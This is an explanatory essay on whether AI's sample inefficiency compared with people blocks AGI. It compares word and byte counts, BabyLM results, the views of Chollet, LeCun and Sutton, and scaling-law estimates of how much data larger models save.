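# Is sample efficiency the key missing ingredient for reaching AGI?

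## How much more data AI needs than people do

Sample efficiency measures how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People are very sample-efficient. A small child who hears the word "zebra" once, while somebody points at one, will often use it correctly from then on. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are, by the usual accounting, very inefficient. Companies train the leading language models on more text than a person could read in a hundred thousand years. Researchers disagree about how wide this gap is and whether AI must close it before it can match human intelligence in general.

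Some of them are also aiming at different things, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) has at least two common definitions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of puzzle and game benchmarks, defines it as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as people do. By that definition, a system that learns less efficiently than people cannot be AGI, however much it has learned. Others define AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work, which such a system might manage if somebody could give it enough practice beforehand.

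The gap in data needs matters because AI companies improve their models largely by collecting or generating examples of each kind of work. This works well when someone can foresee the work, but less well for a job that keeps presenting new problems. The gap has also led to opposite forecasts. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes it as a sign that much better algorithms are possible, while Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that AGI is not close because nobody knows how to find such algorithms.

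### Training efficiency and within-task efficiency

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text and other data. The model then usually goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and learns from rewards for the results. A trained model can still adapt to a new task by using information in its input, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and its effects last only as long as the information stays in the input. Continual learning, which people do without trying, also happens during use, but its effects last, so skill builds up over weeks or years.

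Because a model learns in these different ways, "sample efficiency" can mean two things. Training efficiency is measured over all the data the model has seen since training began. Within-task efficiency is measured only over an already trained system's experience of the new task. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar games, tests within-task efficiency through "action efficiency", which compares the number of moves a system needs to solve a game with the number people need.

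The same model can be very inefficient in training and efficient within a task. The LessWrong essay Byrnes was commenting on notes that a frontier model will often pick up a new notation from a single example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading the documentation once. Training the model to that point took trillions of tokens. Much of the dispute comes from comparing a person's within-task efficiency (a teenager's hours of driving lessons, say) with a machine's training efficiency.

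Language models seem to need a great deal of training before they can learn from examples in a prompt. BabyLM is a yearly contest, running since 2023, to train language models on no more than 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers once hoped to test the entrants by prompting alone, but 100 million words proved too few for robust in-context learning to emerge. It cites earlier work in which the circuits behind in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

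### Counting words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. By adulthood, a person has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours, so they have taken in about 200 million words. Patel says frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold". That is somewhat high. If one word counts as one token, 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's intake, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and 200 trillion is a million times.

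Cognitive scientists tend to count the words a person has encountered by a younger age. BabyLM (2026) puts the figure for a 13-year-old at 100 million, and notes that Chinchilla, a model from 2022, was trained on well over 10,000 times as many. Newer models use even more data. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the same 100 million words with the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. The paper describes the difference as three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give a ratio of 150,000 to one, which is more than five orders of magnitude.

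Until recently, the human figure in these ratios was extrapolated from short recordings, but researchers at Princeton have now come close to measuring it. For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) put cameras and microphones in family homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over roughly the first 1,000 days of a child's life. In the eight homes analysed so far, the speech around each child came to between 6 and 27 million words. If those rates held, a child in the most talkative home would pass 100 million words at about the age of ten, while a child in the quietest would not reach that total by 13. The usual estimate is therefore too high for some children, perhaps by a factor of two to four, but this hardly matters against a ratio of 50,000 or more.

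### Counting bytes

The choice of unit matters far more. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who recently founded the company AMI Labs, prefers to count everything that reaches the brain, and he went through the sum in an interview with Annelies Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has about a million optic nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second:

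16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A token takes up about two bytes of storage, so 10 to 100 trillion tokens come to between 0.2 and 2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A gap of five orders of magnitude has nearly vanished, and the learner on the human side of it is now four years old. (LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.)

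In an earlier version of this calculation, from 2024, LeCun assumed that each fibre carries ten bytes a second. The LessWrong essay checked that figure against recordings from guinea-pig retinas and got about ten bits a second, so the newer figure is about right. The essay also corrects for the overlap between what the two eyes see. Extended to age 12, its corrected total is about 300 terabytes of visual data, roughly four times the 80 terabytes in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, the largest among the open models it lists.

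Bytes are a crude unit, however, because most of what the eye sends in one second repeats the second before, while a writer chose each word in a book. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the figure is 100 billion, a frontier model still gets 100 to 1,000 times as much data. The ratio of AI data to human data can therefore be anywhere from less than one to several hundred thousand, depending on how much weight sensory input is given.

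### Do the senses do the teaching?

Children who cannot see do not fall behind, which suggests that the amount of visual data children receive doesn't explain why they learn so quickly. Byrnes estimates from memory that more than 99% of the sensory data going to the brain is visual, yet he observes that people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need sight. He says the same of deafblind people. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent.

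Blind and deafblind children miss nearly all of the 10¹⁴ bytes and still develop general intelligence, which is strong evidence against the byte count as an explanation. Words alone may not be enough, since these children still touch things, move about, and deal with other people. But those channels carry little data, so whatever they contribute doesn't depend on volume. Byrnes points out that frontier models also train on images, and a fair count would add those to the models' total.

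Small models have so far gained little from learning from images. The 2024 BabyLM challenge had a track for models that learn from both images and text, but no entry beat the organisers' baselines, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). The following year's track drew one entry, which also failed to beat them. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the format they supplied the images in may have held the models back, so the results are better evidence about present methods than about the value of visual input.

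### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Another argument for a smaller gap is that children do not start from nothing. On this view, hundreds of millions of years of natural selection served as pretraining, and childhood is only the final stage of training.

Evolution would have to store what it learned in the genome, and Patel replies that the human genome, at 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold a trained network. His figure is four times too large, which makes his argument stronger. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so takes 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. Patel puts frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, that is 5 terabytes, more than 6,000 times the size of the genome. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells,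 and 6 billion bits shared among them leaves each with less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on the settings of individual connections, so a person has to acquire them over a lifetime.

Evolution may well have passed on a good prior, which is what a learner brings to a task before it sees any data about it. A prior can be very valuable without taking up much room. Patel suggests that evolution found the brain's general design and its reward functions, the built-in drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity that determine what a person learns to pursue. Of these drives, at least curiosity has been used successfully in machines. Agent57, an RL system that rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of a well-known Atari test set, including some where earlier systems had scored next to nothing because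 points were so rare. If this account is right, evolution explains why people learn more efficiently than machines, but the gap is still just as large.

Patel also replies that even if evolution does account for pretraining, an educated person can then pick up a new programming language without a hundred professors, whereas AI companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill long after pretraining. This is a fair point about within-task efficiency, but it only shows how much data the companies buy. They may need less, since they have had little reason to look for the minimum.

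Linguists have a more specific idea of what the genome might supply: limits on which grammars a child considers. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which goes back to Noam Chomsky in the 1960s, is that children must be born with such limits because they reliably arrive at the right grammar, even though the sentences they hear are consistent with infinitely many. Some researchers regard the argument as refuted because language models write grammatical English without these limits, but those models have read trillions of words. BabyLM is a fairer test, and *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews its results. The usual benchmark, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing earns 50% and individual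 people score close to 90%. The best BabyLM model got 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. On forming questions, an example linguists often use, models in this range hardly beat chance, though children have adult-like syntax by the age of five, after about 50 million words. The models also had an advantage no child has, because they read the same text several times. The 2024 round, whose winner holds the 86% record, set no limit on these passes. The 2026 round allows ten, and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), which follows its rules, reports 78%. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute the argument nor show that innate grammar is necessary.

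Words may be easier than grammar. The Princeton team also trained a separate model for each of the eight children in its study, using the speech around that child in the order the child heard it. Raviv and colleagues found that the models worked out units resembling the sounds of English over about a simulated year, then acquired thousands of words at close to the child's own pace. To "acquire" a word here means to recognise a recurring stretch of sound, without grasping its meaning. At the end of each day a model went back over samples of earlier speech, imitating what the brain does during sleep, and without this it learned poorly. When the study appeared in *Science*, Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *N+1* that models given only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words. The models also heard a clean synthetic voice reading the transcripts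 instead of speech in a noisy home. Still, 6 to 27 million words were enough for them to learn this much with no innate knowledge of language.

### What adults bring with them

Most comparisons of people with machines use adults or teenagers, who have had years to build up priors. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) kept players from using some of those priors. They built a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink monster, fetches a key and opens a door. They then redrew the game so that the pictures no longer gave the same hints, but kept the layout and the shortest route the same in every version. A new group of 120 people played each version, with no instructions about the goal.

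| What the researchers hid or changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 minutes |
| What each object is (plain blocks in place of pictures) | 4.3 minutes |
| Which surfaces support walking or climbing | 4.7 minutes |
| What each object is, with misleading pictures (ice cream for spikes) | 6.1 minutes |
| Which surfaces are usable, and which of them are alike | 7.6 minutes |
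| Where the objects are, and what they are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues about objects together | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, up from about three, and wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, which suggests that the typical player would need more than 20 minutes. The cues that mattered most were also the ones people acquire earliest. Infants have some notion of a distinct object at two months, long before they know what a ladder is for.

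For comparison, the team ran a 2017 RL agent on a smaller version of the game because the larger one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge of any of these. It learned more slowly only when things that behaved the same way no longer looked the same.

So prior knowledge makes people about ten times faster at this game, but it doesn't explain all of their speed. In a simpler game that people finished in just under a minute, they made about 3,000 key presses and the agent needed about 4 million. At that rate, people would make 60,000 key presses in 20 minutes, which is still more than 60 times fewer than the agent needed in the simpler game. The players did still have the advantage of knowing that things fall downwards and what the arrow keys do.

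Driving is the most disputed example. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driving software engaged. At 30 miles an hour, that is over 300 million hours, or about 17 million times the teenager's practice. But the teenager has also spent 16 years, around 90,000 waking hours, learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Including those hours lowers the ratio to below 4,000. It would be lower still if we could count only the miles Tesla trains on, which is surely not all of them. Patel also includes the 16 years and gets a similar ratio, between 1,000 and 10,000.

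Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of lessons with a self-driving company's whole training set is unfair, and proposes a comparison that holds experience fixed. A general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years roaming virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then get 30 hours in a real car. He is confident that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. Nobody has run quite this experiment, so his argument rests on the failure of well-funded companies to find a shortcut, which is decent evidence given how valuable the shortcut would be.

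The essay's author partly conceded the point in reply. Waymo and Tesla already train their software partly inside a world model, a learned model of how the surroundings change, including in response to the car's own actions. The author thinks the companies are still missing a few ideas about how to learn from such a model while driving, and that the small computer in the car is much of the problem, since bigger models may need less data. Asked to imagine a way around both problems, the author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, on hardware with more than a thousand times the memory of a Tesla's computer. Two years of nonstop driving is about 17,000 hours, which is several hundred times as much practice as a teenager gets, but only about a fifth of the hours the teenager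 has been awake.

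## The case that AI lacks human-like learning

A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has something that driving software lacks, and researchers disagree about what it is. François Chollet, who devised ARC Prize's puzzles, thinks it is the ability to learn efficiently. Yann LeCun thinks it is a world model, which he says no system will get from text alone. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks the problem is that language models stop learning when people start using them. Solving any one of these problems could leave the other two unsolved.

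### Skill that data can buy

Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could have learned many other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its developers may have written the skill in or supplied millions of practice games. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can reach any level of skill they like, and a high score then reflects the knowledge or data they supplied.

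Chollet therefore defines intelligence as a rate: how much new skill a learner gets out of what it already knew and what it has since experienced. His full formula also weights each task by its value and each course of training by its probability. Without those weights, it comes to this:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Skill is the level the learner has to reach. Chollet measures everything else against the shortest computer program that could perform the task at that level:

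- Priors are the fraction of that program already present in the learner at the start.
- Experience is the relevant, new information that the learner receives in training, divided by the program's length.
- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction somebody would still have to write, given the learner's starting state and the simplest program that would have been perfect in training. If the test is just like the practice, this is zero, and success earns nothing.

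Suppose three systems reach the same skill at one task, and count that skill as 1.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Intelligence on this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a fast learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 |
| B, a slow learner | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 |
| C, with most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.05 |

System A starts with a tenth of the solution, gets another four tenths from its training examples and works out the remaining half. System B also reaches the solution, but only after seeing the same examples six times. Chollet counts repetitions only until a system has learned the material. A and B would score equally on a test of skill, but by his formula A is five times as intelligent. System C practised the least but has the lowest intelligence score, because its developers built nearly all of the solution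 into it.

A language model may resemble B or C, depending on what we treat as the learner. Task-relevant knowledge from pretraining counts as experience if the learner is the untrained network, and as a prior if it is the trained model. Either way, it goes in the denominator of the score. But only relevant information counts, so the trillions of tokens a model has read about other things barely lower its score, and we can't calculate that score from raw word counts alone.

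Nobody can calculate the score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Chollet also concedes that it would be impractical to measure prior knowledge in full. So he designed a test on which people and machines would start with roughly equal prior knowledge. Each puzzle in the original ARC gives about three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only the kind of knowledge infants seem to have, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Machines have since made progress on the later versions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model in September 2026.

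ARC Prize's definition of AGI makes sample efficiency essential regardless of the evidence. A system that cured diseases and ran companies after an enormous amount of training would still not qualify. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* comes close to this position when it calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". Chollet was more modest in 2019, when he wrote that many definitions may be valid and that he did not claim his was the only true one.

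The definition rests on a practical claim, though, which could turn out to be false. Chollet agrees that skill is a good measure when the task, exactly as specified, is all we want from a system, but he thinks it is a bad one when the system has to cope with situations its creators did not plan for. ARC Prize adds that an AI would need to be able to acquire new skills before it could speed up innovation. Someone who holds the other definition can reply that a system trained in enough skills might cope and innovate anyway. Only evidence of what such systems can do would settle the disagreement.

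### Predicting what matters

LeCun objects to both the data and the method. Predicting the next token works for text because the list of tokens is finite, so a model can give each one a probability. LeCun explains to James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that this doesn't work for the next frame of a video, because there are far too many possible frames to list and much of what happens next can't be predicted from the earlier frames. He gave Gamble the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when the hand lets go, but not in which direction, and a system trained to get every pixel right has to keep guessing the direction. LeCun spent about ten years trying to make pixel prediction work and says he was "essentially failing".

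His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an input such as a stretch of video into a representation, a set of numbers that summarises it. A second network, the predictor, uses the representation of the available input to predict the representation of what is missing or comes next. Training compares the predicted representation with the actual one, rather than comparing pixels. The encoder can therefore leave out the direction in which the pen falls and keep the fact that it falls. But the encoder could also give the same output for every input, which would make the predictions accurate but useless, so training has to push it to keep as much information as possible. LeCun compares the result to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position of every molecule in it.

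In a world model, the prediction also depends on the action the system is considering. To plan, the system searches for a series of actions whose predicted result matches its goal. LeCun's argument bears on sample efficiency because a system that can try out actions in a model needs to try fewer of them in reality, and it may cope with situations it has never met. Language models, in his account, need training for every situation they may face. Companies pay experts to write answers for them, but those answers never cover every question.

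By LeCun's own byte count, however, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as a language model, so his complaint must be about the kind of data and what a system learns from it, rather than the amount. He told Manyika that he hopes to pretrain a general model on large amounts of data from many sources, so that it can then learn from a small experiment. Language model companies defend pretraining in the same way. If LeCun is right, the next step is a different training objective and a great deal of video. Children who are blind from birth are evidence against the need for video, but not against the new objective, since touch and hearing also provide things to predict.

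He is less convincing on what language models cannot do. He told Gamble that they are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions and have no way to search for an answer. But he told Manyika that this applies only to "pure" language models, and accepted that a system that generates many candidate answers and picks the best is doing a form of search. Few leading models are pure in that sense, since most have been through reinforcement learning and can work at a problem for a long time before answering. He also makes large exceptions for coding and mathematics, where he thinks that manipulating symbols more or less is the reasoning.

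In July 2026, LeCun explained at the RAISE summit why he had left Meta and why he still considers language models a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building world models for industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. In September, he called pixel prediction a false problem in a talk at ECCV, a computer vision conference, according to Leiphone's Chinese report *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

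### Learning that never stops

Sutton's objection is mainly about what happens after training. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Patel that a language model learns what a person did in some situation, whereas an animal acts and learns from what happens next. Infants wave their hands about without examples of how to move each muscle. Squirrels get no schooling, and Sutton thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

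Patel objected that a model can notice halfway through a maths problem that its approach is failing, and start again. Sutton was not persuaded, because unexpected events in a conversation do not change the model itself. His former student Khurram Javed made the point more precisely in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). He accepts that models adapt to new context, but thinks their weights must be able to change too. His example of this deeper learning is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet, and it is hard to imagine written notes having the same effect.

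Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" implies that a company couldn't teach a model everything in advance. The world is far more complex than any one mind, if only because it contains many other minds, so whatever a mind knows is a rough approximation. The best it can do is fit that approximation to the part of the world it is in, and it can do this only once it is there.

Sutton regards synthetic data, which companies generate by machine to get past the limits of internet data, as "a big mistake" for the same reason. The program that generates the data is tiny compared with the world, so it leaves out details such as the wear in a particular robot's motors or what an investor in a meeting is thinking. Javed worries that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. Someone who wanted a drone to navigate by echo, as a bat does, would first have to hire experts who knew how to simulate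 that.

The interviewer, Sonya Huang, pointed out that several self-driving companies have trained mostly in simulation and done well. Javed replied that engineers had to keep fixing the simulator whenever they found that it differed from the road, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and fix it itself. The method did work for driving, as Huang said, but it relied on continual repairs by engineers. A company may be willing to pay for that work for driving, but not for each of a thousand smaller jobs.

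Sutton's claim that language models' "weights never change" is no longer true of every product. Cursor, which makes programming tools, updates its code-completion model with data from large numbers of users. Javed accepts this as continual learning but thinks it is wasteful, because one person cannot teach their own copy anything specific. Cursor has a good reason to pool the data, though, because updating a network on a single example tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

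Sutton believes that forgetting is "totally curable" with two changes. First, the system would learn a separate step size for each weight, which determines how far the weight moves after an error. Most weights would then barely move on a new example. Second, the network would keep adding new units with random weights and let training find out which are useful, because an ordinary network gets all its randomness at the start and gradually loses it. Javed thinks these methods can't be added to an existing model, so a company would have to train a new one from scratch.

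In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Sutton wrote that current deep learning methods "need not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas", in a post quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The lab's long-term aim is to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with today's memory chips but may be feasible in five to ten years. The agent would learn from each moment as it happens, without storing or replaying data. The lab has one early result so far, described in The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. In the founders' own tests, a method that learns step sizes picked out the predictive signals, while the standard training method also absorbed the noise.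 Giving up replay looks risky, since the Princeton models that learned words from family recordings did poorly without it.

This is primarily a claim about continual learning. In *The Oak Architecture* (2025), Sutton also calls for world models, learnable high-level knowledge, and systems that learn how to generalise. But in the version of the abstract on MIT CSAIL's website, he writes that "most of all" we need agents that learn continually from first-person experience. The 20 watts are a target for energy, which Chollet treats as a separate kind of efficiency. A system could learn continually and still need a million examples of everything, but it would not be much use, because one person's working life does not supply that many. Continual learning of the sort Javed wants therefore depends on sample efficiency, though Sutton seldom puts it that way.

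If a company trained a model as capable as today's best on no more words than a person takes in by adulthood, Chollet would have to call it a huge advance. LeCun would object that the model had still learned from text and had no proper world model, and Sutton that its weights were still frozen. They would also disagree on a remedy. Chollet recommends building in the basic knowledge that infants seem to have. In his best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton warns against relying on human knowledge in this way, because such methods have usually eventually been outperformed by ones that make better use of computing power. LeCun is happy for a system to learn a good deal by watching video, while Sutton wants it to learn from its own actions.

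### Learning on the job

In his June 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, Patel had already argued that employees are valuable mainly because they pick up context, study their own failures and improve over months, while a language model never gets better at the job. He compared using one to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, sending each away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person, for any white-collar work. Patel is less pessimistic than Sutton, and in their interview he defended language models as a foundation on which continual learning could start.

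Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while another practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expected the second to have the better career, and said models are like the first student, only more so. Sutskever allowed that evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving. But people also quickly learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for, so he suspects that people have a better way of learning. Of all these views, his is the closest to Chollet's.

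Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, said in October 2025 that AI companies are making "ghosts" rather than animals. He meant that their systems imitate what people have written and lack what evolution builds into an animal. He thought agents that could work like an employee were about a decade away, partly because current agents can't be relied on to remember what they are told.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, is closer to those who trust in scaling. Around the start of 2026, he said that companies should push scaling as far as it will go, but that AGI would probably also take one or two more breakthroughs. He listed continual learning and world models among what was still missing.

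## The case that scale makes up for the gap

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, trusts scaling more than Hassabis does. In February 2026 he discussed the data gap with Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He agreed that models need trillions of tokens and people don't, and called this a genuine puzzle, but said "it may not matter". His view goes back to 2017, when he argued in "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" that clever methods matter little compared with a few basic ingredients: computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, and an objective that a model can keep getting better at. He says RL now improves with scale just as pretraining did.

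People who hold this view may mean that training is worth its cost however much data it uses, that larger models will need less data, that trained models already learn quickly from their input, or that AGI doesn't require human-like learning. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### Paying for training once

Amodei places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning, because a language model starts from random weights while a baby's brain starts with its regions already connected to particular senses. The genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network, so the comparison doesn't explain the gap in sample efficiency. It is more useful for thinking about the cost of training, which a company pays once before running as many copies of the model as it can afford, much as evolution did its work once for everybody.

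Patel estimates that an adult has taken in about 200 million words. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens has therefore taken in about as much language as half a million adults combined. If its copies do the work of more than half a million people, it has used less data per worker than people do.

Dwarkesh Patel accepts this argument in his essay on data, despite his doubts about how well models learn. A person who had to read every public GitHub repository before they could program would not be worth training. But a model can be trained on all that code, and a company can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

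But the cost can be shared only if many customers want the same skill. Patel told Amodei that his video editors spend months learning his tastes and what his audience likes. Hardly anyone else needs that knowledge, so one customer would have to pay the whole cost of teaching it to a model. That cost can be high even after pretraining. Patel notes that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common RL method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. A company can afford this to teach a model to format Word documents, but the model would need a cheaper way to learn a single podcaster's preferences.

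### How much less data a bigger model needs

The claim that size makes up for data comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, and found that larger models were "significantly more sample-efficient", meaning they reached the same loss after fewer tokens. They therefore advised companies to use most of any extra computing power to make models larger. Based on the exponents quoted in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), ten times the computing power called for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much data.

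The paper behind Chinchilla, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), recommended a more even split, of about 20 tokens per parameter. One of its methods was to fit this formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third is the penalty for having finite data. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs.

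The formula also shows how much data unlimited size could save. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger has to make do with 1% less data. That cuts the size penalty by a% and raises the data penalty by b%. A model is compute-optimal, meaning it has the lowest loss for its budget, when the two effects cancel out:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

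The size penalty is then b/a times the data penalty, and the two add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. In an infinitely large model the size penalty vanishes. Such a model can therefore let its data penalty grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before its loss is as high as the original model's, and it gets there with less data by a factor of:

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The formula gives 8.5 with the Chinchilla constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Patel used the same formula and rounded the answer to ten.

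Those constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the published values. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give 7.1. A separate fit to another dataset in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with both exponents at 0.353, also gives 7.1.

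The saving is larger for a model that has read more than the compute-optimal amount of data, because such a model is using data to make up for its small size. Many companies choose this deliberately, since small models are cheaper to run. According to *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), the median model of 1 to 10 billion parameters now reads 1,040 tokens per parameter. If a model has read k times the compute-optimal amount, the saving becomes (1 + (b/a) × k^b)^(1/b). Taking 20 tokens per parameter as optimal:

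| Tokens per parameter | Saving from unlimited size, original constants | Saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 times | 2.8 times |
| 20 | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
| 200 | 29 times | 29 times |
| 1,040 | 87 times | 104 times |

So Patel's factor of ten is far too low for a typical small model. It is about right for the largest models, if he is also right that they have about 5 trillion parameters. They would then be trained on 2 to 40 tokens per parameter, given 10 to 200 trillion tokens in total, and even unlimited size would reduce the data they need by a factor of at most about 12. The brain has about 20 times as many synapses as those models have parameters. If one synapse is worth one parameter, enlarging a compute-optimal model to the size of a brain would reduce the data it needs by a factor of only four to five, which is very little compared with a gap in words of at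 least 50,000 times.

The formula could be wrong at such extremes, which are far outside the range of the experiments. It adds a penalty for limited model size to a penalty for limited data, whereas *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which the two interact. On one collection of training runs, that law's error in extrapolating to new model sizes was about a third of Chinchilla's. Loss is also a narrow measure. Language models already predict the next token better than people do, so next-token prediction isn't what people learn so efficiently. And the formula describes only one way of training, in which the model mostly reads fresh text once.

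### Getting more out of the same text

Companies had little reason to train models any other way while text was plentiful. That is changing, because the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples each year. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could do with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens, about what a person takes in by adulthood.

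With the usual settings, repeating the text or enlarging the model soon caused overfitting, meaning the model memorised its training text and got worse at predicting other text. The team prevented this with much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by shrinking the model's weights a little at every step. The largest models did best with 30 times the usual strength. The team then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which helps because each model learns different features of the text. Averaging five models of 1.4 billion parameters each worked as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much data. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. The team tested datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens and predicts that the gain will persist with larger ones.

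They also gave an existing model extra training on mathematical text. Eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens, scored 40.6% when their predictions were averaged, while a single copy trained in the usual way on all 73 billion scored 39.2%. The usual training was a weak baseline, so this comparison exaggerates the gain in data efficiency, which appears to be more than 17-fold. With the same 4 billion tokens, nearly two fifths of the improvement came just from updating the weights after smaller batches of text.

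In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest gain reported in 2026. They trained models of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, roughly the number of words a 13-year-old has encountered. Instead of training each model from scratch, they repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, and saved a copy of the model at every low point. Each new copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before. They then combined the copies, giving more influence to those that worked well together. After 960 total passes over the data, the combined model matched the loss of a reference model trained on about 12.9 times as much data. On three question-answering tests, the equivalent figure was 16 times. Ordinary averaging of separate models had already reached about 10 times by loss, so the new techniques account for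 only part of the gain. The combined model still got only 49% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science (unrelated to ARC Prize) on which guessing earns about 25%.

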